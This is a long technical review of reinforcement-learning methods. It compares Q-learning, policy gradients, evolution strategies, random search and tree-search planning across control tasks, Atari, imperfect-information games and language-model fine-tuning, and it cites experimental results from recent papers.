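Q-learning has to find the action with the highest estimated value. This is easy with Atari's 18 joystick moves, but the simulated dog in the DeepMind Control Suite has 38 continuous controls. Even if each control had only three settings (full force in either direction, or off), there would be 3³⁸ combinations, about 1.35 quintillion.

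A policy-gradient method learns from the actions it samples, so it never has to compare every possible action. For continuous controls, the network can output a mean and a spread for each control, so 38 controls require only 76 numbers.

For this reason, actor-critic methods long dominated continuous control. Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning*, showed that a small change to DQN was enough to compete with them. Their agent, DecQN, allows each control only two or three settings and learns a separate estimate for each setting of each control. The value of a full action is the average of these estimates:

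Q(s, a) = (1/M) · Σ Qⱼ(s, aⱼ)

where M is the number of controls and aⱼ is the setting of control j. To maximise the average, the agent can simply choose the best setting for each control separately. For the dog, the network needs 3 × 38 = 114 outputs.

Seyde and colleagues tested DecQN with ten runs per task and the same hyperparameters throughout. It performed about as well as D4PG and DMPO, two leading actor-critic methods, including on the dog task. They also ran ordinary DQN with the same three settings per control, and it matched DecQN on simple bodies but ran out of memory on complex ones. Both agents used Q-learning and the same coarse actions, so the problem was the number of action combinations.

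Adding up separate estimates for each motor can make it harder to learn coordination. Suppose the reward is 1 if two motors push in the same direction and −1 if they push in opposite directions. If both motors move at random, left and right each have an average reward of 0, so the separate estimates don't favor either direction. DecQN struggled with a one-step game of this kind. It succeeded when the game lasted 1,000 steps and the motors controlled acceleration, because each motor could then use the current velocity to coordinate with the other.

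Coarse actions can also be a bad idea on real machines. *Growing Q-Networks* (2024) notes that switching between extremes can waste energy and wear out hardware, but that a finer set of actions can make coordination harder. Benchmark scores don't reflect energy use or wear unless the reward accounts for them.

Tavakoli, Ghiassian and Rakićević (2024), in *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients*, instead kept the full range of actions. Their method, QMLE, samples candidate actions and picks the one with the highest Q-value to approximate the maximum over all actions. It also trains a second network to predict which actions have come out best, and draws some of the next candidates from it. The critic takes the action as an input, so it can apply what it learns about one action to similar ones.

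QMLE matched or beat DDPG, its closest actor-critic relative, on 14 of 16 control tasks, although it trained for 10 to 100 times fewer steps. It fell behind DMPO on bodies with many controls. When Tavakoli and colleagues removed the second network and sampled candidates uniformly, performance dropped sharply, especially with many controls. With that network, cutting the candidates from 1,000 to 2 barely changed performance.

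These experiments suggest that policy gradients owe much of their success with continuous actions to reusing what they have learned about good actions instead of searching from scratch each time. Q-learning can do this too, and it can also avoid a weakness of methods such as DDPG, which improve an action in small steps. On a test problem with two reward peaks, the method behind DDPG always climbed the lower peak, even though its critic had learned where the higher one was. QMLE found the higher peak when some of its candidate actions were drawn from the whole action range.

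### Why Q-learning overestimates

The maximum also introduces a bias, the overestimation that TD3 was designed to counter. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is 1 unless both are −1, which happens a quarter of the time, so the maximum averages 0.5 even though each estimate averages 0. With 18 actions, the maximum is almost always 1.

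Bootstrapping can then turn a small error into a large one. If every state in a long episode has two such actions, each target includes the bias from the next state and adds to it. The bias b settles where b = γ(b + 0.5), which gives b = 49.5 for γ = 0.99, even though the environment gives no reward. This is an extreme case, because real errors vary in size from state to state.

Overestimation can harm the agent's choices when it raises the estimated values of some actions more than others, typically because the agent has tried those actions less and their estimates are noisier. If it raises every action's value by the same amount, the agent's choices don't change.

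Double DQN reduces the bias by choosing the action with one network and estimating its value with another. In the example, if the second network's errors are independent of the first's, its estimate for the chosen action is as likely to be −1 as +1, so the average is 0. In practice the two networks are related, so some bias remains. TD3's paired critics reduce the same bias in actor-critic methods, where training pushes the actor toward actions that the critic overestimates. *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2026) describes TD3 as the standard choice for learning deterministic policies in applied work.

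PPO avoids this bias because its critic estimates the average return under the current policy, without taking a maximum over actions. The critic can still be wrong, but its targets don't systematically favour overestimates.

### Why value estimates can diverge

Value estimates can also grow without limit when an algorithm combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) examines this combination. Function approximation means replacing a table that has a separate entry for each state with a network or formula that shares weights across states.

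An example with one shared weight, w, shows the problem. The estimated value of state A is w, and that of state B is 2w. A always leads to B, B always ends the episode, and there are no rewards, so the correct value of w is 0. If w starts at 1 and γ is 0.9, the target for A is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The agent raises w to bring A's estimate closer to 1.8, but this also raises B's estimate and therefore A's next target. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08. After 100 updates of A alone, w is about 2,200.

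Removing any one of the three ingredients fixes this. With a table, updating A would leave B unchanged. Without bootstrapping, the target for A would be the actual return, 0. On-policy data would include a visit to B after every visit to A. Updating B multiplies w by 0.6, so each episode would multiply w by 1.08 × 0.6 = 0.648, and w would shrink towards 0.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that bootstrapping methods can fail to converge because they usually don't minimise a fixed objective. The targets move as the estimates change, and the estimates may never catch up. However, convergence is guaranteed with on-policy data and a linear value function.

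DQN combines all three ingredients and still learned to play Atari, so the combination doesn't always fail. *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020) reports that deep networks tend to show "soft" divergence, in which the estimates become badly wrong but don't grow indefinitely. Policy gradients aren't guaranteed to be stable either. PPO uses a neural network and bootstraps from its critic, and there is no general proof that it converges.

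### PQN: Q-learning without a replay memory

Later versions of DQN keep learning stable with a replay memory and a target network, an older copy of the network that supplies the targets and changes only occasionally. But the target network delays the spread of new information, and the replay memory uses storage and computing time. SLM-Lab left replay-based Q-learning out of its 2026 Atari benchmark because it ran at 230 frames a second, compared with about 1,500 for the on-policy methods.

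In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) removed both devices. Their algorithm, PQN (parallelised Q-network), runs many copies of the environment at once and learns from the newest data, as A2C and PPO do. For stability, it relies on layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within a layer to have an average of 0 and a fixed spread.

Gallici and colleagues proved that layer normalisation, combined with a small penalty on large weights, can prevent divergence. They split the condition for stability into one part that depends on off-policy data and another that depends on the network's nonlinearity. Layer normalisation limits the first part, whatever policy the data come from, and makes the second shrink as the network gets wider. The weight penalty offsets what remains. On Baird's counterexample, a small problem designed to make off-policy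 learning diverge, the estimates converged, and most of the improvement came from layer normalisation.

PQN still uses Q-learning's maximum in its targets, so it remains off-policy even though its data are recent. It blends returns over different numbers of steps instead of using one-step targets. On a sample of ten Atari games, it beat PPO on final score and sample efficiency, and trained in one hour, while PPO took two and a half. Across all 57 games, it reached the human reference score on 40. It needed more frames than Rainbow to reach the same median score, but far less time, since Rainbow takes about three days per game.

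The results were closer on Craftax, a large survival game with a long series of goals. After a billion steps, PQN scored 16% and PPO 15.3%, both using networks with memory of earlier observations. PQN's weakest Atari games were mostly those where rewards are hard to find. It explores by making occasional random moves, as DQN did, and stable learning doesn't improve this way of exploring.

Gallici and colleagues then changed one component at a time. Removing layer normalisation significantly lowered the Atari scores. Adding back a replay memory of a million steps left the final score unchanged but made training about six times slower. This is stronger evidence about replay than any comparison between DQN and PPO, because only the replay memory changed. When a fast simulator can supply new experience, Q-learning doesn't need a store of old experience to do well. The finding doesn't carry over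 to slow simulators or real robots, where reusing old experience may be the only way to get enough training data.

Other researchers have since built on PQN. For example, *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) uses it as the basis for an Atari agent with a different image-processing network.

### Ranking actions and estimating their values

A common argument for policy gradients is that a policy can be simpler than a value function. If action A leads to a return of 100 and action B to 99, Q-learning has to estimate both returns accurately enough to detect a difference of 1. A policy only has to make A more likely than B, and doesn't need to represent either return.

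The policy is easier to represent, but learning that A is better is still difficult. If returns have a standard deviation of about 10 points between episodes, it takes around 800 tries of each action before a difference of 1 is twice its standard error. A baseline removes the shared 100 from the policy-gradient update, but it doesn't remove this noise.

Q-learning can find the best policy even when some of its value estimates are wrong. Seyde and colleagues tested DecQN on a two-step game in which its separate estimates couldn't represent all the payoffs. The estimates were wrong when the agent trained on entirely random moves, but when only half its moves were random, they became accurate around the best policy and the agent solved the game. Errors in the values of bad actions didn't matter as long as those actions still had lower estimates than the best one.

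Q-learning and policy gradients are also less distinct than they look. Tavakoli and colleagues cite proofs that the two are equivalent for small sets of actions if the policy gradient includes a bonus for randomness. In the two-move game, the policy trained with such a bonus went right with probability 0.88 after a first move right. This probability follows from the values of the two options for the second move, 2 and 0, because e²/(e² + e⁰) = 0.88. Given the size of the bonus, the difference of 2 can be calculated from the probability. The policy therefore contains the differences between the values, but not their overall level.

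So the argument from simplicity plausibly explains some wins by policy gradients, but these experiments don't establish that it does. A direct test would vary how hard a task's values are to represent while holding the best policy, the rewards and the difficulty of exploration constant.

### Games that call for random play

In rock-paper-scissors, any fixed choice loses to an opponent who knows it. The best policy is to play each move with probability 1/3. An agent that always takes the action with the highest value can't do this, however accurate its estimates are. DQN's occasional random moves barely help. If DQN prefers rock and moves at random 10% of the time, an opponent who always plays paper still wins 0.9 points per game on average.

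Choosing actions in proportion to their estimated values doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose a win with rock scores 2 points and any other win scores 1. The best policy is to play paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against an opponent who plays this way, all three moves have an average value of 0, so the agent can't work out from the values alone that it should play paper more often than the other two.

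A policy network can represent any set of probabilities, but it may not learn the right ones. When two copies of an agent train against each other at rock-paper-scissors, one may learn to play rock, so the other switches to paper, the first switches to scissors, and so on. Such cycles led many researchers to use methods from game theory, such as fictitious play, which repeatedly trains a best response to the average of all past policies. Averaging also lets value-based agents play randomly, because an average of different deterministic policies is random.

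In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested whether the more elaborate methods were necessary. They suspected that PPO had done badly in earlier comparisons because researchers had set its bonus for randomness too low. A larger bonus discourages the policy from settling on one move, and PPO's limit on the size of each update slows the cycling.

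They measured exploitability, the average score of an opponent who knows the agent's policy and plays perfectly against it. If exploitability is zero, no opponent can expect to gain anything when the players take each role equally often. They wrote programs to compute it exactly for five games: one version of Liar's Dice, two of tic-tac-toe and two of Hex on a small board. In the tic-tac-toe and Hex games, players can't see their opponent's moves. Each of the five games has between 6 and 27 million situations that a player can distinguish.

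The study compared three general policy-gradient methods (PPO, PPG and MMD) with four specialised ones:

- NFSP, based on fictitious play.
- PSRO, which trains best responses to mixtures of earlier policies.
- ESCHER, based on regret minimisation, which shifts play towards actions that would have done better in the past.
- R-NaD, a policy-gradient method designed to stop the cycling.

For each algorithm and game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 sets of hyperparameters with three runs each. They then ran each of the best five sets ten more times with new random seeds, for 7,000 runs in total across all algorithms and games.

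The general policy-gradient methods did best and performed about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD came close to them or matched them in a few cases, PSRO was mostly far behind, and ESCHER was never competitive. Direct matches between the trained agents gave a similar ranking.

Rudolph and colleagues do not treat the question as settled. Four of their five games are very similar, they tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, and preliminary tests suggested that all the algorithms were still improving when training stopped after 10 million steps. They also tuned the methods they expected to lose, although they published every run so that others could check.

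The comparison also left out ordinary DQN. The argument against a greedy value policy in these games rests on the mathematics of rock-paper-scissors and needs no experiment. The 7,000 runs add evidence that a general policy-gradient method, with enough randomness, can do at least as well as several methods designed for these games.

### Why language models use policy gradients

Policy gradients also became the standard way to train language models by reinforcement learning. A language model gives a probability for every next token (a word or part of a word), so it is a policy before this training starts. A policy gradient can adjust those probabilities directly, raising them for replies that earn a high reward. Q-learning would need the model's outputs to represent future returns instead of probabilities.

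A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can also produce about 10⁴⁷⁰ different replies of 100 tokens, and a policy gradient needs only a sample of them. Tavakoli and colleagues list language-model training among the problems with complex actions where policy gradients are the usual choice. But a model that picks one token at a time has only 50,000 options at each step and already computes a number for each, so the size of the action space doesn't rule out Q-learning.

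There are two plausible reasons for preferring policy gradients when training language models. The reward often arrives only when the reply is complete, so a method can score whole replies without a critic that predicts the value of every unfinished sentence. The model can also generate new replies itself, without a robot or slow physical simulator, so the need for fresh data is less of a problem. Tavakoli and colleagues tested only simulated control, where they found that Q-learning could adopt much of what had made policy gradients successful.

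## When do evolution strategies and random search beat gradient-based learning?

Evolution strategies (ES) can beat methods such as DQN and A3C when episodes are long and actions have delayed effects. Random search can win when good policies are common enough to find by sampling. But evolutionary methods got some of their best-known wins simply because the other algorithms discounted late rewards so heavily that they were optimizing a different objective.

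### Noise in the actions and noise in the weights

Salimans and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why episode length should matter. Both policy gradients and ES estimate a gradient by adding random noise, but a policy gradient adds noise at every step by sampling the action, whereas ES perturbs the weights only once per episode.

For an episode of T steps with return R, the two estimates of the gradient are

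Policy gradient: R · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

ES: R · ε/σ

where the sum runs over all T steps. The argument compares how much these estimates vary between episodes:

1. On a hard task, the return depends only weakly on any single action. If the method also subtracts a good baseline from R, the variance of each estimate is roughly the variance of R times the variance of the factor that follows it.
2. If both methods explore to a similar extent, the variance of R is about the same for both. Any difference must come from the second factor.
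3. For the policy gradient, the second factor is a sum of T terms. Each action is a fresh draw, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up. The total grows roughly in proportion to T.
4. For ES, the second factor comes from one perturbation. Its variance is 1/σ² for each weight, however long the episode lasts.

For example, suppose a single weight x sets the probability of going right at every step. At x = 0, every action is a coin toss. Each term of the sum is then +½ or −½, with a variance of ¼, so the variance of the sum is 2.5 over 10 steps and 250 over 1,000 steps. For ES with σ = 1, the corresponding variance is 1 in both cases.

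Averaging over n episodes divides the variance of the gradient estimate by n. If episodes become ten times longer and the variance of the return stays the same, the policy gradient needs ten times as many episodes for an equally precise estimate, and so 100 times as many steps. ES needs the same number of episodes, so only ten times as many steps.

The argument applies to the simplest policy gradient, which multiplies each action's term by the whole episode's return. It also covers only the noise, though the underlying gradient may be larger for one method than for the other.

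Most policy-gradient methods in use reduce the noise in two ways, both of which can bias the estimate. The first is discounting, which gives an action little credit for rewards that arrive much later and so leaves out most of the noise from later actions. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away has a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. Discounting does little harm if the effects of actions fade quickly, but it gives the agent almost no reason to prepare for something 500 steps ahead.

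The second is bootstrapping from a critic, which passes the critic's errors into the gradient. Salimans and colleagues therefore expect ES to have an advantage when episodes are long, actions have lasting effects and there are no good value estimates.

How often the agent acts should also have little effect on ES. On Pong, Salimans and colleagues had the agent choose a new action every one, two, three or four frames, which changes the number of decisions per game by up to a factor of four. ES learned about equally fast at every setting, converging after around 100 weight updates. They did not run a policy gradient at the same settings, so the experiment supports only the claim about ES.

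### Long episodes and large networks

ES searches over a network's weights, which may number in the millions. *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2019) derives upper bounds on the number of samples needed to reach a point where the gradient is nearly zero, using noise in either the actions or the weights. The bound is proportional to p²H⁴/ε⁴ for noise in the actions and d²/ε³ for noise in the weights, where p is the number of action dimensions, H is the number of steps per episode, d is the number of weights and ε is the tolerance.

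Doubling the episode length therefore multiplies the first limit by 16, and doubling the number of weights multiplies the second by 4. Neither change affects the other limit. Both limits are worst-case guarantees, so a method may need far fewer samples.

Vemula and colleagues tested both parts of this claim. In the first test, a network with 21,840 weights classified a handwritten digit under one of ten labels and received a reward of +1 or −1. With only one step per episode, REINFORCE beat augmented random search (ARS), a relative of ES.

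Vemula and colleagues ran the second test on the MuJoCo tasks Swimmer and HalfCheetah, using linear policies with only 16 and 102 weights, respectively. They varied the episode length and ran each method ten times. ARS did worse than action noise in short episodes but better in long ones, the longest they report being 200 steps.

These results fit the theory well. But the experiments used plain action-noise methods without a critic, so they don't show that ES would overtake PPO or SAC as episodes get longer.

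### Skiing

The Atari game Skiing looks like an ideal case for the argument about long episodes. The player steers downhill through gates. According to the *Skiing* page in the Farama Foundation's documentation for the Atari simulator, the only reward is the time taken, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate.

The agent loses reward for time at every step but for missed gates only at the finish. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) reports that a run takes about 500 steps for a near-optimal policy, 1,300 for a random one and 4,500 for a player who slows down a lot. At four frames per step, each step takes about 0.07 seconds. With γ = 0.99, the 5-second penalty for missing a gate 500 steps before the finish is discounted to 5 × 0.0066, or about 0.03 seconds, which is less than the time penalty for a single step.

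Discounting also gives the agent a reason to delay finishing. Suppose it is about to finish after missing ten gates and will then receive a 50-second penalty. With γ = 0.99, waiting one more step adds 0.07 seconds but reduces the discounted penalty by 1%, or 0.5 seconds, so the agent does better by never finishing. With γ = 0.9998, waiting reduces the penalty by only 0.01 seconds, so the agent does best to finish at once.

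DQN and Rainbow are also handicapped because they clip every reward to between −1 and 1, so a final penalty for missing 20 gates counts no more than a penalty for missing one.

The same 2021 paper introduces C-DQN, a version of DQN with a modified loss that can't keep rising each time the target network changes. With unclipped rewards and γ of about 0.9998, C-DQN scored −3,697 on Skiing. This beats the human reference of −4,337 and the best score from Such and colleagues' genetic algorithm, −5,541. This γ favoured Skiing, but the result shows that Q-learning can do very well on the game.

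DQN scored −29,751 with everything except the loss the same. A longer discount horizon was therefore not enough, because DQN's value estimates became unstable.

*Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) describes another approach, in which an agent learns how much each earlier state contributes to a later reward and credits that state directly, instead of passing the reward back one step at a time. The agent solved Skiing in under 1.5 billion steps.

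Skiing is poor evidence for ES because ES had the worst score of all the methods in the 2017 comparison, although it used no discounting. The GA and random search did well under the same total-score objective. The delayed penalty helps explain why DQN struggled, but something else must explain why ES did too.

### Swimmer

Swimmer is a clearer case. A body made of three sticks has to swim forward for 1,000 steps, and the reward at each step is its speed, measured at the neck. Evolutionary methods easily score over 300, and the best published score cited in *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer* (Franceschetti, Lacoux et al., 2022) is 362, from ARS. Deep reinforcement-learning methods barely reached 100.

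Franceschetti and colleagues compared the movements the policies learned. The best policies swim like a snake. The others throw the tail forward at the start, which produces a burst of speed at the neck, and then move slowly or get stuck.

With γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry 63% of the total weight and the last step has a weight of 0.00004. The early lunge gives a higher discounted return than steady swimming, so the agents had found a good solution to the discounted objective they were trained on. The benchmark scored them on the undiscounted total, which the evolutionary methods were trained to maximise.

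Franceschetti and colleagues raised γ to 0.9999, which gives the last step a weight of 0.90. Four standard algorithms then scored above 300, though two of them were somewhat unstable: TD3, SAC, TQC (a relative of SAC) and TRPO (the predecessor of PPO). *Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020) had already attributed short-sighted behaviour on Swimmer to discounting, but raising γ within the same algorithms tests that explanation much more directly.

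The other methods did worse on Swimmer because discounting biased their objective, not because ES estimates its gradient more precisely in long episodes (the variance argument). A win for ES on Swimmer is therefore weak evidence about the algorithms unless the comparison also tried a higher γ.

This affects the Swimmer result that Salimans and colleagues reported. ES matched TRPO's final score with 30% as many steps, but that score was only 128.

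### Exploring with a whole network

Such and colleagues offer three other explanations for the success of evolutionary methods and random search on Atari.

One advantage of evolution strategies and random search is that a network with perturbed weights explores consistently. It reacts the same way each time it reaches the same state, and a change to its weights can push its actions in many states in the same direction. Suppose the agent has to move right 20 times in a row to reach a reward. If it chooses between left and right by coin toss, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. A network whose weights happen to favour right may succeed every time.

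ES explored differently from TRPO on the Humanoid task, in which a simulated human body learns to walk. Salimans and colleagues saw ES produce gaits they never saw from TRPO, such as walking sideways or backwards.

Another explanation is that a GA can escape a local optimum where gradient methods, which move in small steps, can get stuck. The GA needs only one mutated copy that performs better, even if the networks between that copy and the original perform worse.

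Good policies may also be unusually common near the random starting weights. On five games (Enduro, Frostbite, Kangaroo, Skiing and Venture), the GA's median score in its first generation beat A3C's final score. The GA had only sampled random networks by then, so selection and jumps between optima can't explain these scores.

Random search's wins are the best evidence for this last explanation, but they don't rule out the first, because every random network is also a consistent policy that random search tests for a whole episode. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure how often random networks play well, then give DQN or A3C the same kind of consistent exploration.

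### The Image Hard Maze

Such and colleagues also tested a task in which following the reward leads the agent into dead ends. In their Image Hard Maze, a wheeled robot has 400 steps to reach a goal, guided by an 84 × 84 pixel image of the maze from above. Its reward increases as it gets closer to the goal in a straight line. Two dead ends lie close to the goal, so an agent that always reduces this distance gets stuck.

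They compared four reward-seeking methods with *novelty search*, which ignores the reward and favours agents that do something new. An agent's behaviour was its final position in the maze. After each generation, the algorithm measured the average distance from each agent's position to the 25 nearest positions in the current population or an archive of earlier ones. The agents with the highest averages became parents. The algorithm was otherwise the same GA.

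| Method | What it maximised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GA with novelty search | Distance from earlier final positions | Reached the goal |
| GA | Reward | Stuck in the second trap |
| ES | Reward | Stuck near the first trap in 8 of 10 runs, and in the second trap in 2 |
| DQN | Reward | Stuck in the second trap |
| A2C | Reward | Stuck elsewhere in the maze |

The ordinary GA failed too, so evolution alone did not solve the maze. Novelty search succeeded because it kept sending robots to new places until one reached the goal. Such and colleagues also had to choose a useful measure of behaviour. Final position is an obvious choice in a maze, but new behaviour is harder to define in Seaquest. DQN and A2C used only their default exploration, and better exploration methods might have helped them.

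ES failed for a different reason from the GA. It had trouble getting through a narrow corridor. Such and colleagues attribute this to ES maximising the average score of the perturbed networks, whereas the GA keeps the best ones. Suppose one perturbed network in ten gets through and scores 10, while the other nine crash and score 0, giving an average of 1. If networks that stop short of the corridor all score 2, ES will favour stopping short, but the GA will keep the network that scored 10.

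### What evolutionary methods give up

Using only the total score discards information. In a game of 100 unrelated choices, each with its own immediate reward, the noise in the total has a standard deviation ten times that of a single reward. Detecting the effect of one choice from totals therefore takes about 100 times as many samples. Q-learning can compare the rewards of the choices directly.

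The amount of data ES needs varies by task. On most Atari games, ES needed 3 to 10 times as much data as A3C to reach the same score. Salimans and colleagues also compared ES with TRPO on six MuJoCo tasks. The table shows the ratio of ES steps to TRPO steps needed to reach the same level, where 100% is TRPO's progress after 5 million steps.

| Task | 50% of TRPO's progress | 100% |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.49 | 0.58 |
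| Hopper | 3.64 | 6.94 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 0.48 | 1.23 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Swimmer | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Walker2d | 5.69 | 7.88 |

ES was more economical on some tasks, but it needed seven or eight times as many steps on Hopper and Walker2d.

Evolution strategies (ES) can train much faster on parallel hardware. ES took 11 hours to solve Humanoid on one machine with 18 processor cores, about as long as standard methods take, but only 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. This speedup is useful when simulation takes little compute, but it doesn't help a single robot that has to collect its own experience.

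ES also depends on how the network turns weights into behaviour, which is why it needed virtual batch normalization on Atari, although the GA did not. On the hopping and swimming tasks, Salimans and colleagues had ES choose each force from ten fixed levels, because perturbing the weights changed continuous actions too little.

How hard a problem is for ES depends on how many independent directions affect the score, so the number of weights matters less than Vemula and colleagues' formula might suggest. If every input to a linear model appears twice, the model has twice as many weights but the problem is no harder, and ES behaves identically once the noise and step size are halved. On Atari, Salimans and colleagues got slightly better average results with the larger of two networks.

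Evolutionary methods also differ greatly from one another. On Humanoid, the GA took about 1,500 generations to pass the standard threshold of 6,000 points, while ES took about 100, and the GA still did slightly worse. Such and colleagues could not explain why the GA was so slow on Humanoid when it had found good Atari policies so quickly. One possibility is that Humanoid offers many small improvements, which would suit ES because it uses the results of every perturbed network.

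### Fine-tuning language models

The variance argument seems to fit language models well, since a 500-token reply is an episode of 500 steps, often with a single reward at the end. But the models have billions of weights, and for years most researchers thought this ruled out ES.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied ES to all the weights of seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. It used only 30 perturbations per update, compared with 10,000 or more in earlier work on much smaller networks. Each perturbed model always chose its most probable next token, so all the randomness came from perturbing the weights.

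Their main task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. They compared ES with PPO and with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores several replies to the same question and uses their average score in place of a critic. All the methods used the same number of training examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the GRPO results are for groups of 30 replies.

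| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | **14.4** |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | **37.3** |
| Qwen 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | **60.5** |
| Qwen 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | **66.8** |
| Llama 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | **16.8** |
| Llama 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | **51.6** |
| Llama 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | **61.2** |

ES usually matched the other methods' results with less than 20% as many examples. Qiu and colleagues used the same ES settings for every model but tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each experiment.

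In a second task, they rewarded a model for short answers. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense unless the reward included a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model. ES did not do this in their experiments, even without a penalty. The rewards from ES also varied less across four runs, with standard deviations of 0.004 and 0.008 in two settings, compared with 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO.

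Qiu and colleagues explain these results much as Salimans and colleagues did. GRPO adds randomness at every token, while ES adds it once per reply, which should give a steadier estimate. They also suggest that averaging over perturbed weights smooths a jagged reward, but say this still needs direct evidence.

A later comparison did not find the same lead for ES. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same ES code but a different implementation of GRPO. They tested two small models on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems, and GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons. Most gaps were 4 percentage points or less, but on Countdown with the Llama model, GRPO scored 37.6% and ES 15.2%.

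Both papers tested the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown. Qiu and colleagues got 37.3% with ES and 14.8% with GRPO, while Abdi and colleagues got 53.0% with ES and 56.4% with GRPO. GRPO's score nearly quadrupled between the two papers, so differences in implementation, settings or evaluation affected the results far more than the choice of algorithm did in the second paper. If long replies made policy gradients too noisy to work well, GRPO should not have reached 56.4% on the same task.

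Abdi and colleagues also found that ES damaged other abilities. As they trained the Qwen model on Countdown with ES, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by about 10% from its peak. It kept falling after the Countdown score stopped improving, while the accuracy of the model trained with GRPO stayed stable. After 500 updates, ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had.

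This is to be expected with so few perturbations. Each ES update is a weighted sum of 30 random directions in a space of more than a billion dimensions, so most of the movement probably has nothing to do with the task. Qiu and colleagues had found that ES changed a model's replies less than GRPO did, but they measured this on prompts from the training task, which would not reveal damage on other tasks.

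Newer versions of ES need less computation. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, which builds each perturbation of a weight matrix from two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this can reduce the random numbers needed from 16.8 million to 8,192. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), Kaya and Hashemi calculated that, under a simplified model of the reward, using thin matrices adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance at this width. They tested an improved version of EGGROLL in 14 settings with models of up to 14 billion parameters, but compared it only with the original.

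### Random search around a trained model

The variance argument doesn't explain how ES can work with 30 perturbations and billions of weights. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) describes two related findings that may help explain this: fine-tuning a language model requires changes in relatively few independent directions, and the reward curves sharply in only a few of them. The effective size of the search is then far smaller than the number of weights.

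In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tested an idea closer to Such and colleagues' third explanation, that good solutions are common near the starting point. They added random noise to the weights of Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and counted how often the scores improved. Scores improved more often for larger models, and extremely rarely for untrained networks.

RandOpt is a training method based on this finding. It tries up to 5,000 random perturbations of the original weights, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers by voting. With the same amount of training computation, it matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES in most comparisons on models with up to 8 billion parameters. RandOpt makes no sequence of updates, so its success can't come from a more precise gradient.

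RandOpt had an advantage in the comparison because it used 50 models to answer each question, while PPO and GRPO each gave a single answer. Gan and Isola also found that part of the improvement came from better answer formatting.

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the model's weights unchanged. They added a random bias to its scores for possible next tokens, then selected and combined the results. This matched or beat perturbing all the weights on most reasoning tasks. They conclude that varied outputs, selection and voting can produce the gains even if there are no better models nearby in weight space.

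*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) provides a check that doesn't depend on voting. For each of 18 models, it tried 300 random perturbations, kept the 20 that scored best on a set of problems and tested them on new ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, some of the selected perturbations still improved the score for 12 of the models, but on average only a fifth did. This suggests that some nearby models are better, but that most of those selected scored well by chance on the problems used to choose them.

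Random search therefore seems to work on language models because of what they have already learned, whereas on the Atari game Frostbite it found good policies among untrained networks. Gan and Isola conclude that once a model is large and well trained, the choice between gradients, evolution and random guessing matters much less.

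## When does planning by search beat learning alone?

Planning by search helps most clearly when the agent has an accurate simulator and the right move depends on an exact sequence of later moves, as in Go. On many Atari and control tasks, search helps mainly by improving what the agent learns during training, and adds little after that. Search can also fail completely, usually because the agent's model of the environment is wrong or the agent has never found the rewards it needs to plan for.

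### How search corrects a network

Each trial of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) selects a path through the tree, adds one new position, evaluates it and uses the result to update the value estimates along the path. Early versions evaluated a position by playing random moves to the end of the game. AlphaZero and MuZero use a learned value instead, so a trial can stop after a few moves and still take account of the rest of the game.

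Suppose the network gives left a probability of 0.8 and right 0.2, but positions after left evaluate to 0.3 and positions after right to 0.6. Under AlphaZero's selection rule with c = 1.25, if the first trial goes left, so do the next six. Each visit to left shrinks its bonus and raises the bonus for right, and on the eighth trial right has the higher score, 0.66 against 0.63. Right has about 30 of the first 50 visits and about 700 of the first 800.

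The network trains on these visit counts, so a search of 800 trials would teach it to play right almost 90% of the time instead of 20%.

### Three uses of a model

Comparisons of planning with learning often mix three different conditions:

- The agent searches with an exact simulator, as AlphaZero does.
- The agent searches with a model it has learned, as MuZero does.
- The agent learns a model but uses it only in training, as DreamerV3 does.

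Only a search that uses the game's actual rules gives the agent information that a model-free learner doesn't have. AlphaZero uses the rules to compute each new position in the tree, rule out illegal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero gets the list of legal moves only for its current position. Deeper in the tree it relies entirely on its network, and its search can continue past the end of the game.

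### Search with an exact simulator

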